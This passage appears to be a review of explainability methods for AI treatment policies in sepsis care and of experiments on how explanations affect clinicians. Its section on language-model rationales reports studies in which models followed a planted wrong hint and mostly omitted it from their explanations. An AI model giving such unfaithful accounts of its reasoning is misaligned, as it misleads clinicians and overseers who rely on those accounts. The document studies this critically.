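Suppose only three patients in a given state got a high vasopressor dose, and two of them survived. The estimated survival rate is 67%. Removing one survivor from the data would lower it to 50%, a drop of 17 points. If 67 of 100 patients had survived, removing one survivor would lower the rate by only a third of a point.

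The patients who most influence a recommendation aren't always similar to the one being treated. One of 100 very similar patients may have almost no influence, while a much sicker patient may have a lot because a Q-value also depends on what happens in later states. In the toy model, most of A's value came from patients who recovered at the second step, and a few unusual records at that step could change the recommendation at the first step.

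This method's advantage is that somebody can read the patient's notes. If both survivors of the high dose were already recovering when they got it, a doctor could reasonably disregard the recommendation. Deaths may also have an innocent explanation, such as a decision to stop treating a dying patient. But Cinà and colleagues warn that explanations can reveal whether somebody's data were used in training, and showing a past patient's record would make that risk especially direct. Hospitals might therefore prefer to let developers review influential cases rather than show them at the bedside.

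### What if the patient or the treatment had been different?

The simplest way to produce a counterfactual explanation is to change one of the patient's measurements and run the policy again. In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) used this method to audit policies. They altered the measurements of patients in the Boston database and compared each policy's response with the sepsis guidelines.

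One policy gave less vasopressor as lactate rose. High lactate often means the tissues are short of oxygen, so this policy was withdrawing support as patients got worse. A second policy, designed to avoid copying harmful patterns, responded sensibly. Ren and Liao warn that a policy can learn to imitate doctors who were withdrawing treatment from dying patients. A policy that imitates them closely can score well on standard tests, including fitted Q-evaluation, the method Rhee used in the stroke study.

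The audit shows what the policy does and compares it with the guidelines. Some guidelines are based on weak evidence, so a departure is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove harm. Changing lactate alone can also produce an unrealistic patient, since lactate usually rises along with other signs of shock.

Another kind of counterfactual changes the treatment and looks for a sequence that would have led to a better outcome. AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a method for insulin dosing in type 1 diabetes. The computer starts with a sequence of doses and searches for a similar sequence with a higher total reward. In outline, it maximises

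$$R(\tau')-\lambda\, d(\tau,\tau')$$

where $R(\tau')$ is the reward of the new sequence, $d$ is its distance from the original, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for departing from it. Suppose the penalty is one point per unit of insulin. Changing one dose by one unit to gain 10 points scores 9, while changing five doses by two units each to gain 12 points scores only 2. The search therefore favours the small change, which is also easier for a doctor to consider. Developers can fix some doses in advance, for instance when blood glucose is dangerously low.

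The method found better sequences in more than half of the test cases, which came from the diabetes task and a simulated spacecraft landing. It could check the result of each change because the diabetes task ran on an FDA-approved simulator. For sepsis, developers would have to use a model estimated from hospital records, which carries the usual risk of confounding.

### Copying a network into a tree

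In distillation, developers run a trained network on many patient states, record its recommendations, and train a small decision tree to reproduce them. Matsson and colleagues fitted theirs to doctors' decisions instead. A distilled tree's fidelity is the share of states in which it agrees with the network.

In *From Black Box to Bedside*, Lan, Yu and Charles (2025) trained networks on the Boston sepsis records and used three methods to distill them into shallow trees. The trees had a fidelity of at least 0.998, so they differed from the networks in at most two decisions per thousand. At that maximum rate, a patient who stayed for 13 four-hour blocks, the average in Gottesman and colleagues' data, would have about a 2.6% chance of at least one difference, if differences were equally likely in every block.

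With a match this close, the hospital could simply use the tree, as Rudin would recommend. Developers should still look at the few disagreements, which could be concentrated in rare and very sick patients.

Lan and colleagues also report that agreement with clinicians rose from 0.231 to 0.906. The rise came from behaviour cloning, which they added when training the network, before they made any trees. Behaviour cloning penalises a policy for departing from what doctors did, so the higher agreement shows that the penalty worked, not that doctors read the recommendations and approved of them.

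A policy that agrees with doctors 90.6% of the time can change at most 94 decisions in every thousand. Those 94 might be the ones where doctors most need help, or they might be the network's mistakes, and we can't tell which from the agreement rate. The policy's estimated value did not fall when agreement rose by 67.5 percentage points. Either most of the original disagreements made little difference to patients, or the estimate was too crude to show the difference they made. Both explanations weaken the case that the network has found better treatments.

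High agreement does make a policy easier to evaluate. With 90.6% agreement at each of 13 blocks, and the same simplifying assumption as before, about 28% of patients would have followed the policy throughout. With 23.1% agreement, only about one patient in 190 million would have done so. The most useful thing to show a doctor might be a list of situations where the tree and the doctors disagree, with the number of past patients in each.

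### Checking every path through a model

Gross went further with the simulated sepsis policy, using a tool called COOL-MC that combines explanation with formal verification. A model checker is a program that calculates exactly how likely a system is to reach a certain state. Once a policy has fixed the treatment in each state, only the patient's response is uncertain, and the probability of survival $p(s)$ satisfies

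$$p(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,p(s')$$

with $p=1$ for survival and $p=0$ for death. $P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$ under the policy's treatment. The simulation has 717 states, so the program solves one equation for each. This is the same backward reasoning as in the two-step toy model, but it covers every possible course of the illness.

Unlike importance sampling, the model checker gives an exact answer, and it can answer more specific questions than how many patients survive. Gross defined low blood pressure as the lowest quarter of values and severe organ failure as the highest quarter of scores on a standard scale.

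| Question about the simulation | Answer |
|---|---|
| Under any policy, how many patients at least will have low blood pressure at some point? | 52.7% |
| Under any policy, how many at least will have severe organ failure at some point? | 44.3% |
| Under the trained policy, how many survive without ever getting fluid or a vasopressor? | 21.6% |
| Under the trained policy, how many get the top fluid level and no vasopressor at some point? | 54.1% |
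| Under the trained policy, how many get the top level of both at some point? | 10.3% |

A safety team could use the same method to check how often a policy withholds vasopressors from patients with low blood pressure, one of the hazards that Festor and colleagues counted in the records.

The trained policy had the highest survival rate possible in the simulation, which was unsurprising because Gross had computed an optimal policy and trained a network to copy it. During further training, a safeguard replaced any worse choice with an optimal one. The survival rate showed that the copying had worked, but it did not show which facts the network used.

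Gross investigated this with two further methods. Feature pruning removes one input from the network, and the model checker then recalculates survival. Permutation importance shuffles one input's values among the states and records how often the recommended treatment changes. Both methods ranked the fluid given in the previous four hours as the most important input, so Gross suspects that the policy mainly continues or adjusts the last dose and takes little account of the patient's changing condition.

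Alternatively, the network could be using the previous dose partly as a label for the current state, since each state in the simulation has a single fixed set of 47 values. A developer could test this by changing only the previous dose and checking whether the recommended dose moves with it. Either use of the previous dose could fail with real patients, who have countless combinations of values and may have received their last dose from a doctor who prescribes differently.

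The probabilities are exact for the simulation, but they assume that its states and transition probabilities, which come from Boston patients treated between 2001 and 2012, are correct. In the toy model, A's value of 0.86 depended on a survival rate of 80% at the second step. If that rate came from eight survivors among ten patients, the true rate could plausibly be between 49% and 94%, which would put A's value between 0.64 and 0.96. The model checker would still output 0.86. It also cannot correct for confounding in the records or for differences among the patients grouped into one state. Gross repeats a warning from the simulation's creators that nobody should use it to guide medical practice.

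### Reasons written by a language model

Charts of Shapley values take some practice to read, so several developers have added a language model that writes a reason in ordinary English. Delphi does this, and so does the sepsis system of Kumar and colleagues, which first chooses among no treatment, fluid, a vasopressor or both. It then searches a collection of expert knowledge about sepsis for passages that fit the patient and the chosen treatment. A language model uses these passages to write a rationale, such as one that explains the choice of a vasopressor by citing persistent low blood pressure and raised lactate.

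The language model receives the patient's state and the treatment but, according to the published description, no information about how the software chose that treatment. Two other prediction models can override the reinforcement learning policy if either is confident enough about a treatment. The software might therefore recommend a vasopressor because one of those models crossed its threshold, while the explanation given to the doctor would cite lactate. If the software had picked the vasopressor at random, the language model would have received the same information and could have written the same explanation. Kumar and colleagues call the rationales clinically sound and print two examples, but they report no test of whether the rationales reflect how the software chose.

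Researchers have tested language models that explain their own answers to medical questions, which should be easier than explaining another program's choice. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model listed up to five reasoning steps and quoted the part of the question that each step relied on. The team then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

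Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six other models with 150 questions. Each model listed the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the team removed them from the question one by one. Only 23.3% of the concepts changed the answer when removed. The share was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%), which the team takes as a sign that models often reach the right answer by a shortcut and justify it afterwards.

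These percentages probably exaggerate the problem. A patient with low blood pressure, high lactate and cold skin is in shock, and a doctor would diagnose it even if one of those findings were missing. All three could still be genuine reasons for the diagnosis. Correct answers may come from questions that contain more evidence than necessary.

The removal test can also label a concept necessary when it isn't. One model in the study by Bolla and colleagues gave its usual answer only 73% of the time when asked the same question repeatedly, so some of the changes in its answers after a concept was removed may have been due to chance. In the paper's worked example, one of the "necessary" concepts is DiGeorge syndrome, a diagnosis the model had inferred, which doesn't appear in the case as printed.

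Afolabi and colleagues ran a second experiment that provides better evidence. They added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong answer was correct.

| Model | Followed the wrong hint | Fall in accuracy | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost none |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost none |

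Here the researchers knew what had changed the answer, but most explanations left it out. Spare evidence can't account for this result. Newer models may behave differently, but the finding fits earlier work. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), who found that models rationalised their answers even without a planted hint. The review calls faithfulness the clearest gap in current tests of clinical reasoning and argues that researchers must measure it separately from accuracy.

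Readers also need to check what a study means by "faithful". *Evaluating ChatGPT on Medical Information Extraction Tasks* (2026) counted an explanation as faithful if it matched the text ChatGPT had read, and between 91% and 96% of explanations did. By that standard, the rationale about low blood pressure and lactate would be faithful if the patient had both, regardless of what led the software to its choice.

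A language model could be more useful if developers gave it the Q-values, the margin of error and the number of similar patients, and asked it only to put these into a sentence. A simple program could then check that every number in the sentence was right.

### Can an explanation justify a single decision?

In 2021, two groups of critics argued that hospitals and regulators were expecting too much of post hoc explanations. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, said that current methods were unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. They recommended rigorous validation instead and advised against requiring explanations.

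A central problem is what Holm calls the interpretability gap. An explanation may highlight part of a lung scan without showing what about that part mattered, and doctors tend to assume that the software relied on the same features they would have. Cinà and colleagues reply that this mostly affects images, because any doctor knows what a glucose level means, unlike a single pixel, and can judge whether it should matter. This is a fair point about hospital records, but it only narrows the gap. For the policy that reduced vasopressors as lactate rose, a list of important inputs with lactate at the top might well reassure a doctor, unless it also gave the direction of the effect.

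In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) object that many explanations come from a second algorithm trained to imitate the opaque model's outputs. These explanations may have nothing to do with how the opaque model produced its outputs. Users are then left with "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how the model works. A tiny change in the input can also produce a very different explanation, and after an accident, such explanations could mislead investigators. More recently, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* raised similar concerns about instability and limited fidelity.

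Babic and colleagues would rather have regulators ask for clinical trials and let users vary the inputs to see how the output changes. But for decisions about fairness, such as who gets one of a few dialysis machines, they would use a readable model from the start, even if it were somewhat less accurate.

The criticism applies more to some methods than to others. If a policy always picks the treatment with the largest Q-value, the gap between that value and the others is part of the calculation, so citing it is faithful even when the Q-values are wrong. Rerunning the policy with a different blood pressure also shows how it really behaves, which is presumably why the critics like that approach. A distilled tree is faithful only to the extent that it matches the network, and Shapley values depend on how the software fills in missing measurements. There is least reason to consider a rationale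 faithful when it comes from a language model that never saw the calculation.

But even a perfectly faithful explanation can't justify a dose, because it can't reveal confounding in the records. Cinà and colleagues agree that post hoc explanation methods generally provide no evidence about the effects of treatment.

Holm nevertheless thinks that doctors need explanations in order to make decisions together with patients. Suppose software recommends removing both of a woman's breasts. Telling her that the software has a good record is not enough, because she will want to know why this operation is better than the alternatives. Holm also points out that scientists accept simplified explanations such as the ideal gas law, which is not strictly true of any real gas. The woman does deserve a reason, but trial results for women like her would be a better one than a post hoc explanation. Physicists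 also know roughly when the gas law fails, whereas a doctor usually can't tell when a list of Shapley values is misleading.

The case for post hoc explanation is stronger when the users are developers and auditors. Cinà and colleagues argue that explanations can expose an implausible model before anybody spends years testing it on patients. The critics largely accept this. Babic and colleagues allow that researchers may use imperfect explanations to generate ideas and improve a system. Ghassemi also wanted explanations used to audit and monitor medical AI, according to *Trust and accuracy*, a Schwartz Reisman Institute report on a talk she gave in 2020.

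The COOL-MC result supports this use. The policy's survival rate alone would have given a developer no reason to hesitate. The agreement of two imperfect methods on the same input was enough to raise a specific doubt that further tests could settle. A developer can act on a pattern across hundreds of states without trusting the explanation of any one recommendation.

The result also shows how much the auditor needs to know. Within the simulation, relying on the previous dose was not a fault, since no policy could have saved more patients. It looks like a fault only to someone who knows that treatment should respond to how the patient's organs are functioning and that the simulation leaves a lot out. Gross, who disclaims medical expertise, suggests involving clinicians in future work. Nobody has yet shown that retraining the policy to rely less on the previous dose would make it safer.

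A doctor treating one patient at a time would probably have missed the problem. The fluid a patient has just received is a sensible thing to consider, so an explanation that listed it first would look reasonable in almost any single case. Listing it first in 93.4% of states is suspicious, but only someone looking at the whole policy would see that pattern.

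## Do explanations change what clinicians decide?

An explanation that can't justify a dose might still help a doctor decide whether to give it, for instance by drawing attention to a measurement the doctor had overlooked. A doctor might also ignore a perfectly faithful explanation. Researchers have run dozens of experiments on how explanations affect clinicians' decisions, but most deal with diagnosis and very few with treatment.

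### Trusting, moving and deciding better

Studies of explanations measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse: how much clinicians say they trust the software, whether their decisions move towards its advice, and whether their decisions get better.

A doctor might plan to give 100 ml of fluid an hour, see a recommendation of 200, and settle on 150. Some researchers measure this movement as the weight on advice:

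$$\text{weight on advice}=\frac{\text{final dose}-\text{planned dose}}{\text{recommended dose}-\text{planned dose}}$$

In this example, the ratio is 50/100, or 0.5. If the patient's lungs are already filling with fluid, the doctor has moved halfway towards a mistake. Trust is also a separate measure, since a doctor could rate the software 6 out of 7 and still give 100 ml.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 participants each. Of these, 33 measured performance, 20 measured attitudes such as trust, and 18 measured what clinicians did with the advice. Only five measured all three, so researchers can rarely tell whether greater trust led to better decisions. Most of the evidence on trust is also self-reported. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong,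 Rogers and colleagues, 2026) found 57 studies that measured trust, and 41 of them used participants' own ratings.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), 116 clinicians used AI software that diagnosed moles and pointed out the features behind each diagnosis. The explanations increased the clinicians' trust in the software and their confidence in their own diagnoses, compared with AI that gave no explanations, but did not make their diagnoses more accurate. That could be a problem, because doctors who are more confident but no more accurate may be slower to ask for a second opinion.

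### Eighty-six doctors and two drugs

Nagendran and colleagues tested explanations of the AI Clinician's advice on 86 intensive-care doctors, who had a median of 11 years' experience. Each doctor saw 16 cases from a pool of 24 patients and entered a fluid rate and a vasopressor dose for each one. Every doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients in each:

- no advice
- the doses that other doctors had prescribed for the patient
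- the AI Clinician's recommended doses
- the recommended doses with a short list of measurements as an explanation.

The team then compared the doses for each patient with those from doctors who had seen the same patient without advice.

| What the doctors saw | Difference in fluid (ml per hour) | Difference in vasopressor (micrograms per kilogram per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (p = 0.872) | 0.04 (p = 0.201) |
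| AI dose | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.010) |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

The AI's advice had a large effect. Over 24 hours, 90 ml an hour adds up to about 2.2 litres, twice the difference between the two groups in the ARISE FLUIDS trial. Adding an explanation made no noticeable difference to the doses and little difference to the time doctors took, which was 83 seconds per case with the explanation and 79 without.

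These figures are the differences from what doctors prescribed without advice, in either direction, so 50 ml more and 50 ml less both count as 50. They don't measure how far prescriptions moved towards the recommendation. Some difference would appear even without advice because doctors disagree with one another, which may be why the 70 ml difference for other doctors' doses was far from significant. The result also doesn't show that doctors trust software more than colleagues, since the colleagues' doses, which were real prescriptions, differed in size from the AI's.

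Advice of any kind also affected how much the doctors disagreed. Their prescriptions varied more when the recommended dose was higher than the usual one, and less when it was lower. The AI Clinician tends to recommend less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors give, so its advice might make fluid doses more uniform and vasopressor doses less uniform.

### Useful explanations and influential ones

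After the cases, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations from 1 to 5. Doctors in training gave them an average of 2.22 and senior doctors 1.97. These ratings did not correlate with how closely a doctor's doses followed the explained advice, so Nagendran and colleagues doubt that such ratings are a valid way to evaluate explanations for clinicians. Attitudes to AI and years of experience predicted almost nothing either. The strongest correlation, between experience and vasopressor dose, was −0.086, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

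Sivaraman and colleagues had found a similar gap. Their participants preferred the feature explanation to plain text but did not follow the advice more often when shown that explanation.

A lack of correlation between the ratings and adherence isn't always a bad sign, though. An explanation that shows why the advice doesn't suit a patient is very useful, and the doctor should then follow the advice less. The ratings would correlate with adherence only if explanations helped mainly by persuading doctors. But the average ratings were near 2 out of 5, so few of these doctors probably found the explanations useful for spotting unsuitable advice.

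Nagendran and colleagues suggest several reasons why the explanation had so little effect. The recommended dose alone may have persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion. The explanation may have been too basic. Or the doctors, working through one demanding case after another, may have decided early whether to bother with the explanations and stuck to that decision.

Several doctors also commented that the listed measurements made no physiological sense as reasons for the dose. Their objection was reasonable, because the list explained the choice of cluster and not the dose. The experiment therefore shows that this explanation didn't influence doctors, but it provides much less evidence about whether an explanation comparing the recommended dose with the alternatives would.

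A better explanation might run into a problem that Nagendran and colleagues describe. Doctors may judge an explanation by whether it fits what they already know about the body. If so, they would find explanations least convincing when the software has found a pattern that doctors miss, which is when its advice is most valuable.

The study had other limits. The doctors were volunteers, so they may not be typical. They worked from written cases, so they could not give a dose, wait an hour and see how the patient responded. The recommendations came without a margin of error, and the team didn't record the doctors' reasoning. Nobody knew the right dose for any of the 24 patients, so the study can't show whether the changes in dose would have helped or harmed them.

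### Explanations a doctor can check by looking

The results are better in medical imaging. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 34 that directly measured clinicians' decisions, mostly their diagnostic accuracy, 23 found an improvement, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found that decisions got worse. Trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it. But 33 of the 51 studies had ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers judged only eight to have a low risk of bias.

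In one of the larger experiments, later published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 radiologists, other doctors and trainees to look for bleeding on 50 head scans (*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*). Each participant read every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's answer, and once with the answer and annotations on the scan. The annotations made participants less likely to reject correct advice and improved their performance, especially on difficult scans that did show bleeding.

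*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) gives figures from the published version. The AI was right on about 80% of the scans. When it was right and its answer came with annotations, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times those without AI (95% interval 1.49 to 2.28). For a reader who is right 80% of the time without AI, that would raise accuracy to about 88%. The odds ratio combines the benefits of the AI's answer and the annotations, and it excludes scans the AI got wrong.

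Participants lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. This may be partly because the AI was right four times as often as it was wrong, so they had more chances to reject correct advice.

The annotations probably helped because the participants could check them. A radiologist can look at the marked area and see whether there is blood. A doctor who reads that high lactate contributed to a recommended vasopressor dose can confirm that the lactate is high, but not that the recommended dose is better than half that dose.

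### Do non-specialists gain more?

In an earlier experiment, annotations on chest X-rays seemed to help non-specialists most. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, 2023) gave 222 physicians eight X-rays with a suggested diagnosis, and analysed the results for six. Some suggestions came with an annotation on the image. The annotation raised the accuracy of physicians in internal and emergency medicine by 5.66% (p = 0.042), to about the same level as the radiologists'. The radiologists' accuracy rose by 3.41%, which could have been due to chance (p = 0.120).

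The difference between the two groups is less certain than it sounds, because both gained and the main statistical analysis didn't test whether one gained more than the other. On the hardest X-ray, the annotation also seemed to help the radiologists a lot. So how much an annotation helps may depend less on whether the reader is a specialist than on whether they find the image difficult.

All the suggested diagnoses were also correct, so a physician who accepted every one without checking it would have scored 100%. The study shows that annotations can help physicians reach a correct answer, but not whether the physicians evaluated the suggestions or simply accepted them.

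Other studies have mixed results on whether AI assistance helps experts or non-experts more. Jackson and colleagues found nine studies in which it helped both groups about equally, six in which it helped non-experts more, and two in which it helped experts more. Those studies concern AI assistance in general, but in one study of explanations, experts benefited from them when the AI's confidence in its answer was low, while non-experts did not. Explanations could plausibly help both groups, by showing beginners where to look and giving experts grounds to judge doubtful advice.

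### How much does the explanation add to the answer?

Many experiments compare explained AI with no AI, which measures the combined effect of the advice and the explanation. To isolate the explanation's effect, researchers also need a group that gets the same advice without it. The review by Ud Din and colleagues includes both kinds of comparison, so not all of its 23 favourable studies show that explanations help.

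In one of the studies it counts as favourable, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with the AI's diagnosis, and then with the diagnosis and a map of the areas that had influenced it. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 88.5% with both the diagnosis and the map, but the map added less than one percentage point, which was not statistically significant.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues ran a similar comparison in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asking ten sonographers to estimate gestational age from an ultrasound image. This is closer to dosing than most imaging tasks because the answer is a number, although here the researchers could calculate the error. The AI's estimates reduced the average error by 7.8 days, and the explanations reduced it by a further 1.4 days, which was not significant. Some sonographers did worse with explanations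 than without them. Their confidence rose, but their trust and reliance did not.

Two studies of skin disease had different results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma significantly more accurately with explained AI than with unexplained AI, although only 34 of them improved, while 22 stayed the same and 20 got worse. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) tested 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people. According to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), the physicians' accuracy improved less when a language model explained the AI's diagnosis, though the difference was not significant.

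| Task | Without AI | AI answer alone | AI answer with explanation | Significant effect of the explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans, accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% | No |
| Stage of pregnancy, average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days | No |
| Melanoma, balanced accuracy | Not compared here | 79.9% | 82.7% | Yes |
| Skin conditions, improvement in accuracy | Starting point | 25.8% | 17.7% | No |

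In the first two rows, the AI's answer alone accounts for about 85% of the total improvement. The remaining 15% or so may overstate the effect of the explanations, because the neurosurgeons saw the conditions in a fixed order and could have improved with practice.

Jackson and colleagues' review is also less favourable to explanations than the imaging review. Of 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that clinicians did worse than with unexplained AI.

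Explanations may have a benefit that accuracy does not measure. In the skin study, primary care physicians were no more accurate with the language model's explanations, but their confidence matched their accuracy better. A physician who knows when a diagnosis is doubtful can refer the patient or order a biopsy. Better-matched confidence would also be valuable in sepsis, where a doctor who is unsure about fluid can give a small amount and reassess.

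### Some kinds of explanation do better than others

Most of the imaging studies tested feature attributions, usually heat maps that colour the parts of an image that influenced the AI. Ud Din and colleagues found that these attributions were linked more clearly to clinicians' opinions of the software than to their decisions. In several studies, explanations that show similar cases or name medical concepts, such as a visible feature of a tumour, improved both opinions and decisions. In one, similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%.

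Explanations also seem to work better when they concern the individual patient. Jackson and colleagues describe one study in which such explanations improved performance more than general information about the model did, and another in which they increased agreement with the model's advice. Two studies that compared different explanations of individual cases found no difference in performance.

Extra detail in explanations can do harm. In a study of breast cancer diagnosis, 28 clinicians found the AI harder to understand as its explanations grew more complex, and their diagnoses got worse. Their trust didn't change, so nobody could have detected the problem from trust ratings alone. Strong and colleagues found that displays of explanations or uncertainty helped in 38 of 53 studies, but 22 studies reported that some formats added to clinicians' mental effort or led them to rely on the AI too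 much. Some studies reported both benefits and harms.

People may respond more to the presence of an explanation than to its content. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment outside medicine in which explanations increased the influence of an AI's advice, but good explanations increased it no more than poor ones did.

Explanations may also address the wrong problem. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's background did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's opinion and their own as independent evidence, although both were based on the same scan. A heat map doesn't show a radiologist how much weight to give the AI. A record of how often the AI had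 been right when the radiologist disagreed with it would help more.

The few tests in real hospitals are a further reason for caution. In one, 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with heat maps while treating patients. The model was accurate, but the physicians didn't change their diagnoses.

### Why treatment is harder to study

Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 88 dealt with diagnosis and 26 with treatment. Only four of the treatment studies measured what happened to patients. Of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review, 36 dealt with diagnosis and three with prescribing.

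Part of the reason is that researchers can usually establish whether a scan showed bleeding, but they have no known correct dose for a patient in septic shock against which to score doctors' decisions. A panel of experts would disagree about many of the patients for whom advice would be most useful. Scoring doctors by how closely they followed the policy assumes the policy is right.

This also makes it hard to tell whether clinicians are right to reject advice. When radiologists ignore a correct diagnosis, researchers can count it as a mistake. But seven of the 24 clinicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' study ignored every recommendation about sepsis treatment, and nobody knows whether that would have helped or harmed their patients.

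A dose is also one step in a sequence. A litre of fluid may be a good choice if the doctor checks the patient after an hour and stops at the first sign of trouble, but a bad one if nobody checks until morning. Researchers can't distinguish these cases if the experiment ends when the doctor enters a dose. They could simulate how the patient responds to treatment, but the simulation would rely on a model with the same uncertain assumptions as the policy.

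Measuring survival avoids these problems but takes a very large trial. If unexplained advice lowered mortality from 20% to 18%, a trial would need about 12,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If adding an explanation lowered mortality further, to 17.5%, a trial comparing explained with unexplained advice would need more than 180,000 patients for the same chance. Strong and colleagues cite a randomised trial of decision support for asthma that counted patients' attacks, so treatment advice can be tested on outcomes that matter to patients. Isolating the effect of the explanation is much harder, especially if explanations add as little as they did for the neurosurgeons and sonographers.

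Researchers can still score individual treatment decisions when experts agree that a particular dose would be dangerous. They can then plant that dose among the AI's recommendations and count how many doctors refuse it.

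## Do explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice?

A common argument for explanations is that a doctor who sees why the software recommends a treatment will notice when the recommendation is wrong. To test this, several teams have given clinicians deliberately bad advice and counted how often the clinicians followed it.

### Automation bias and appropriate reliance

A clinician with automation bias may dismiss evidence that contradicts the software, or never look for it. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described the problem in aviation and later found it in medicine. The review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced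 radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so the percentage of advice a doctor follows doesn't measure it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with software that is right two thirds of the time and a user who follows it two thirds of the time. Out of 90 recommendations, 60 are right and the user follows 60. If the user follows the 60 right ones and corrects the other 30, every decision is right. If the user instead follows all 30 wrong ones and only 30 of the right ones, only 30 decisions are right.

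An explanation can expose wrong advice only if it contains a clue that something is amiss. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of AI advice on chest X-rays, sorts explanations by whether the advice is right and how correct radiologists judge the explanation to be:

| | Advice is wrong | Advice is right |
|---|---|---|
| Less correct explanation | Revealing | Confusing |
| More correct explanation | Misleading | Convincing |

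Suppose software recommends three times the appropriate dose of a vasopressor and explains that the patient's blood pressure is low and lactate is high. Both facts are true and are reasons to give a vasopressor, but they don't justify that dose. The explanation is therefore misleading, even though a doctor who checks it will find no error.

### Wrong antidepressants

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) tested 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, on invented patients with depression. Each clinician chose an antidepressant in 17 scenarios, of which five came without advice, eight with a good recommendation and four with a bad one. Five experts had scored 24 drugs for each patient as a best (1), fair (0.5) or poor (0) choice. One of the bad recommendations was venlafaxine for a patient with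 heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

Some recommendations came with no explanation, and some came with a placebo explanation, which was only a statement that the software had used the patient's diagnosis codes. Others came with four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly led to the recommendation, or with relevant prescribing rules, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia. The placebo was meant to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having any explanation.

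| Explanation | Average score with good advice | Average score with bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Facts from the history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Without any advice, the clinicians scored 0.357. Good advice raised the score slightly, possibly by chance, and bad advice lowered it to 0.299 on average. None of the explanations brought the score back up to 0.357. Clinicians scored lowest when bad advice was explained with facts from the history, and this was the only bad-advice score significantly below the unaided one. These facts may have made bad advice more persuasive, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because the 95% interval for that score (0.214 to 0.310) overlaps with the one for bad advice without an explanation (0.250 to 0.345).

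The software would have scored 0.667 by itself. Clinicians who used it scored 0.356, almost exactly what they scored without it. Their average without it was below 0.5, the score the experts gave to a fair choice, so the participants and the experts must have disagreed about many of these patients.

Ignoring the software didn't protect clinicians from mistakes either. Those who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who weren't familiar with it at all. But greater familiarity was associated with lower accuracy and higher confidence.

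### A model that mistook age for pneumonia

In the antidepressant study, the explanations gave clinicians little reason to suspect an error. The explanations in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) did contain a clue to the error. In that study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

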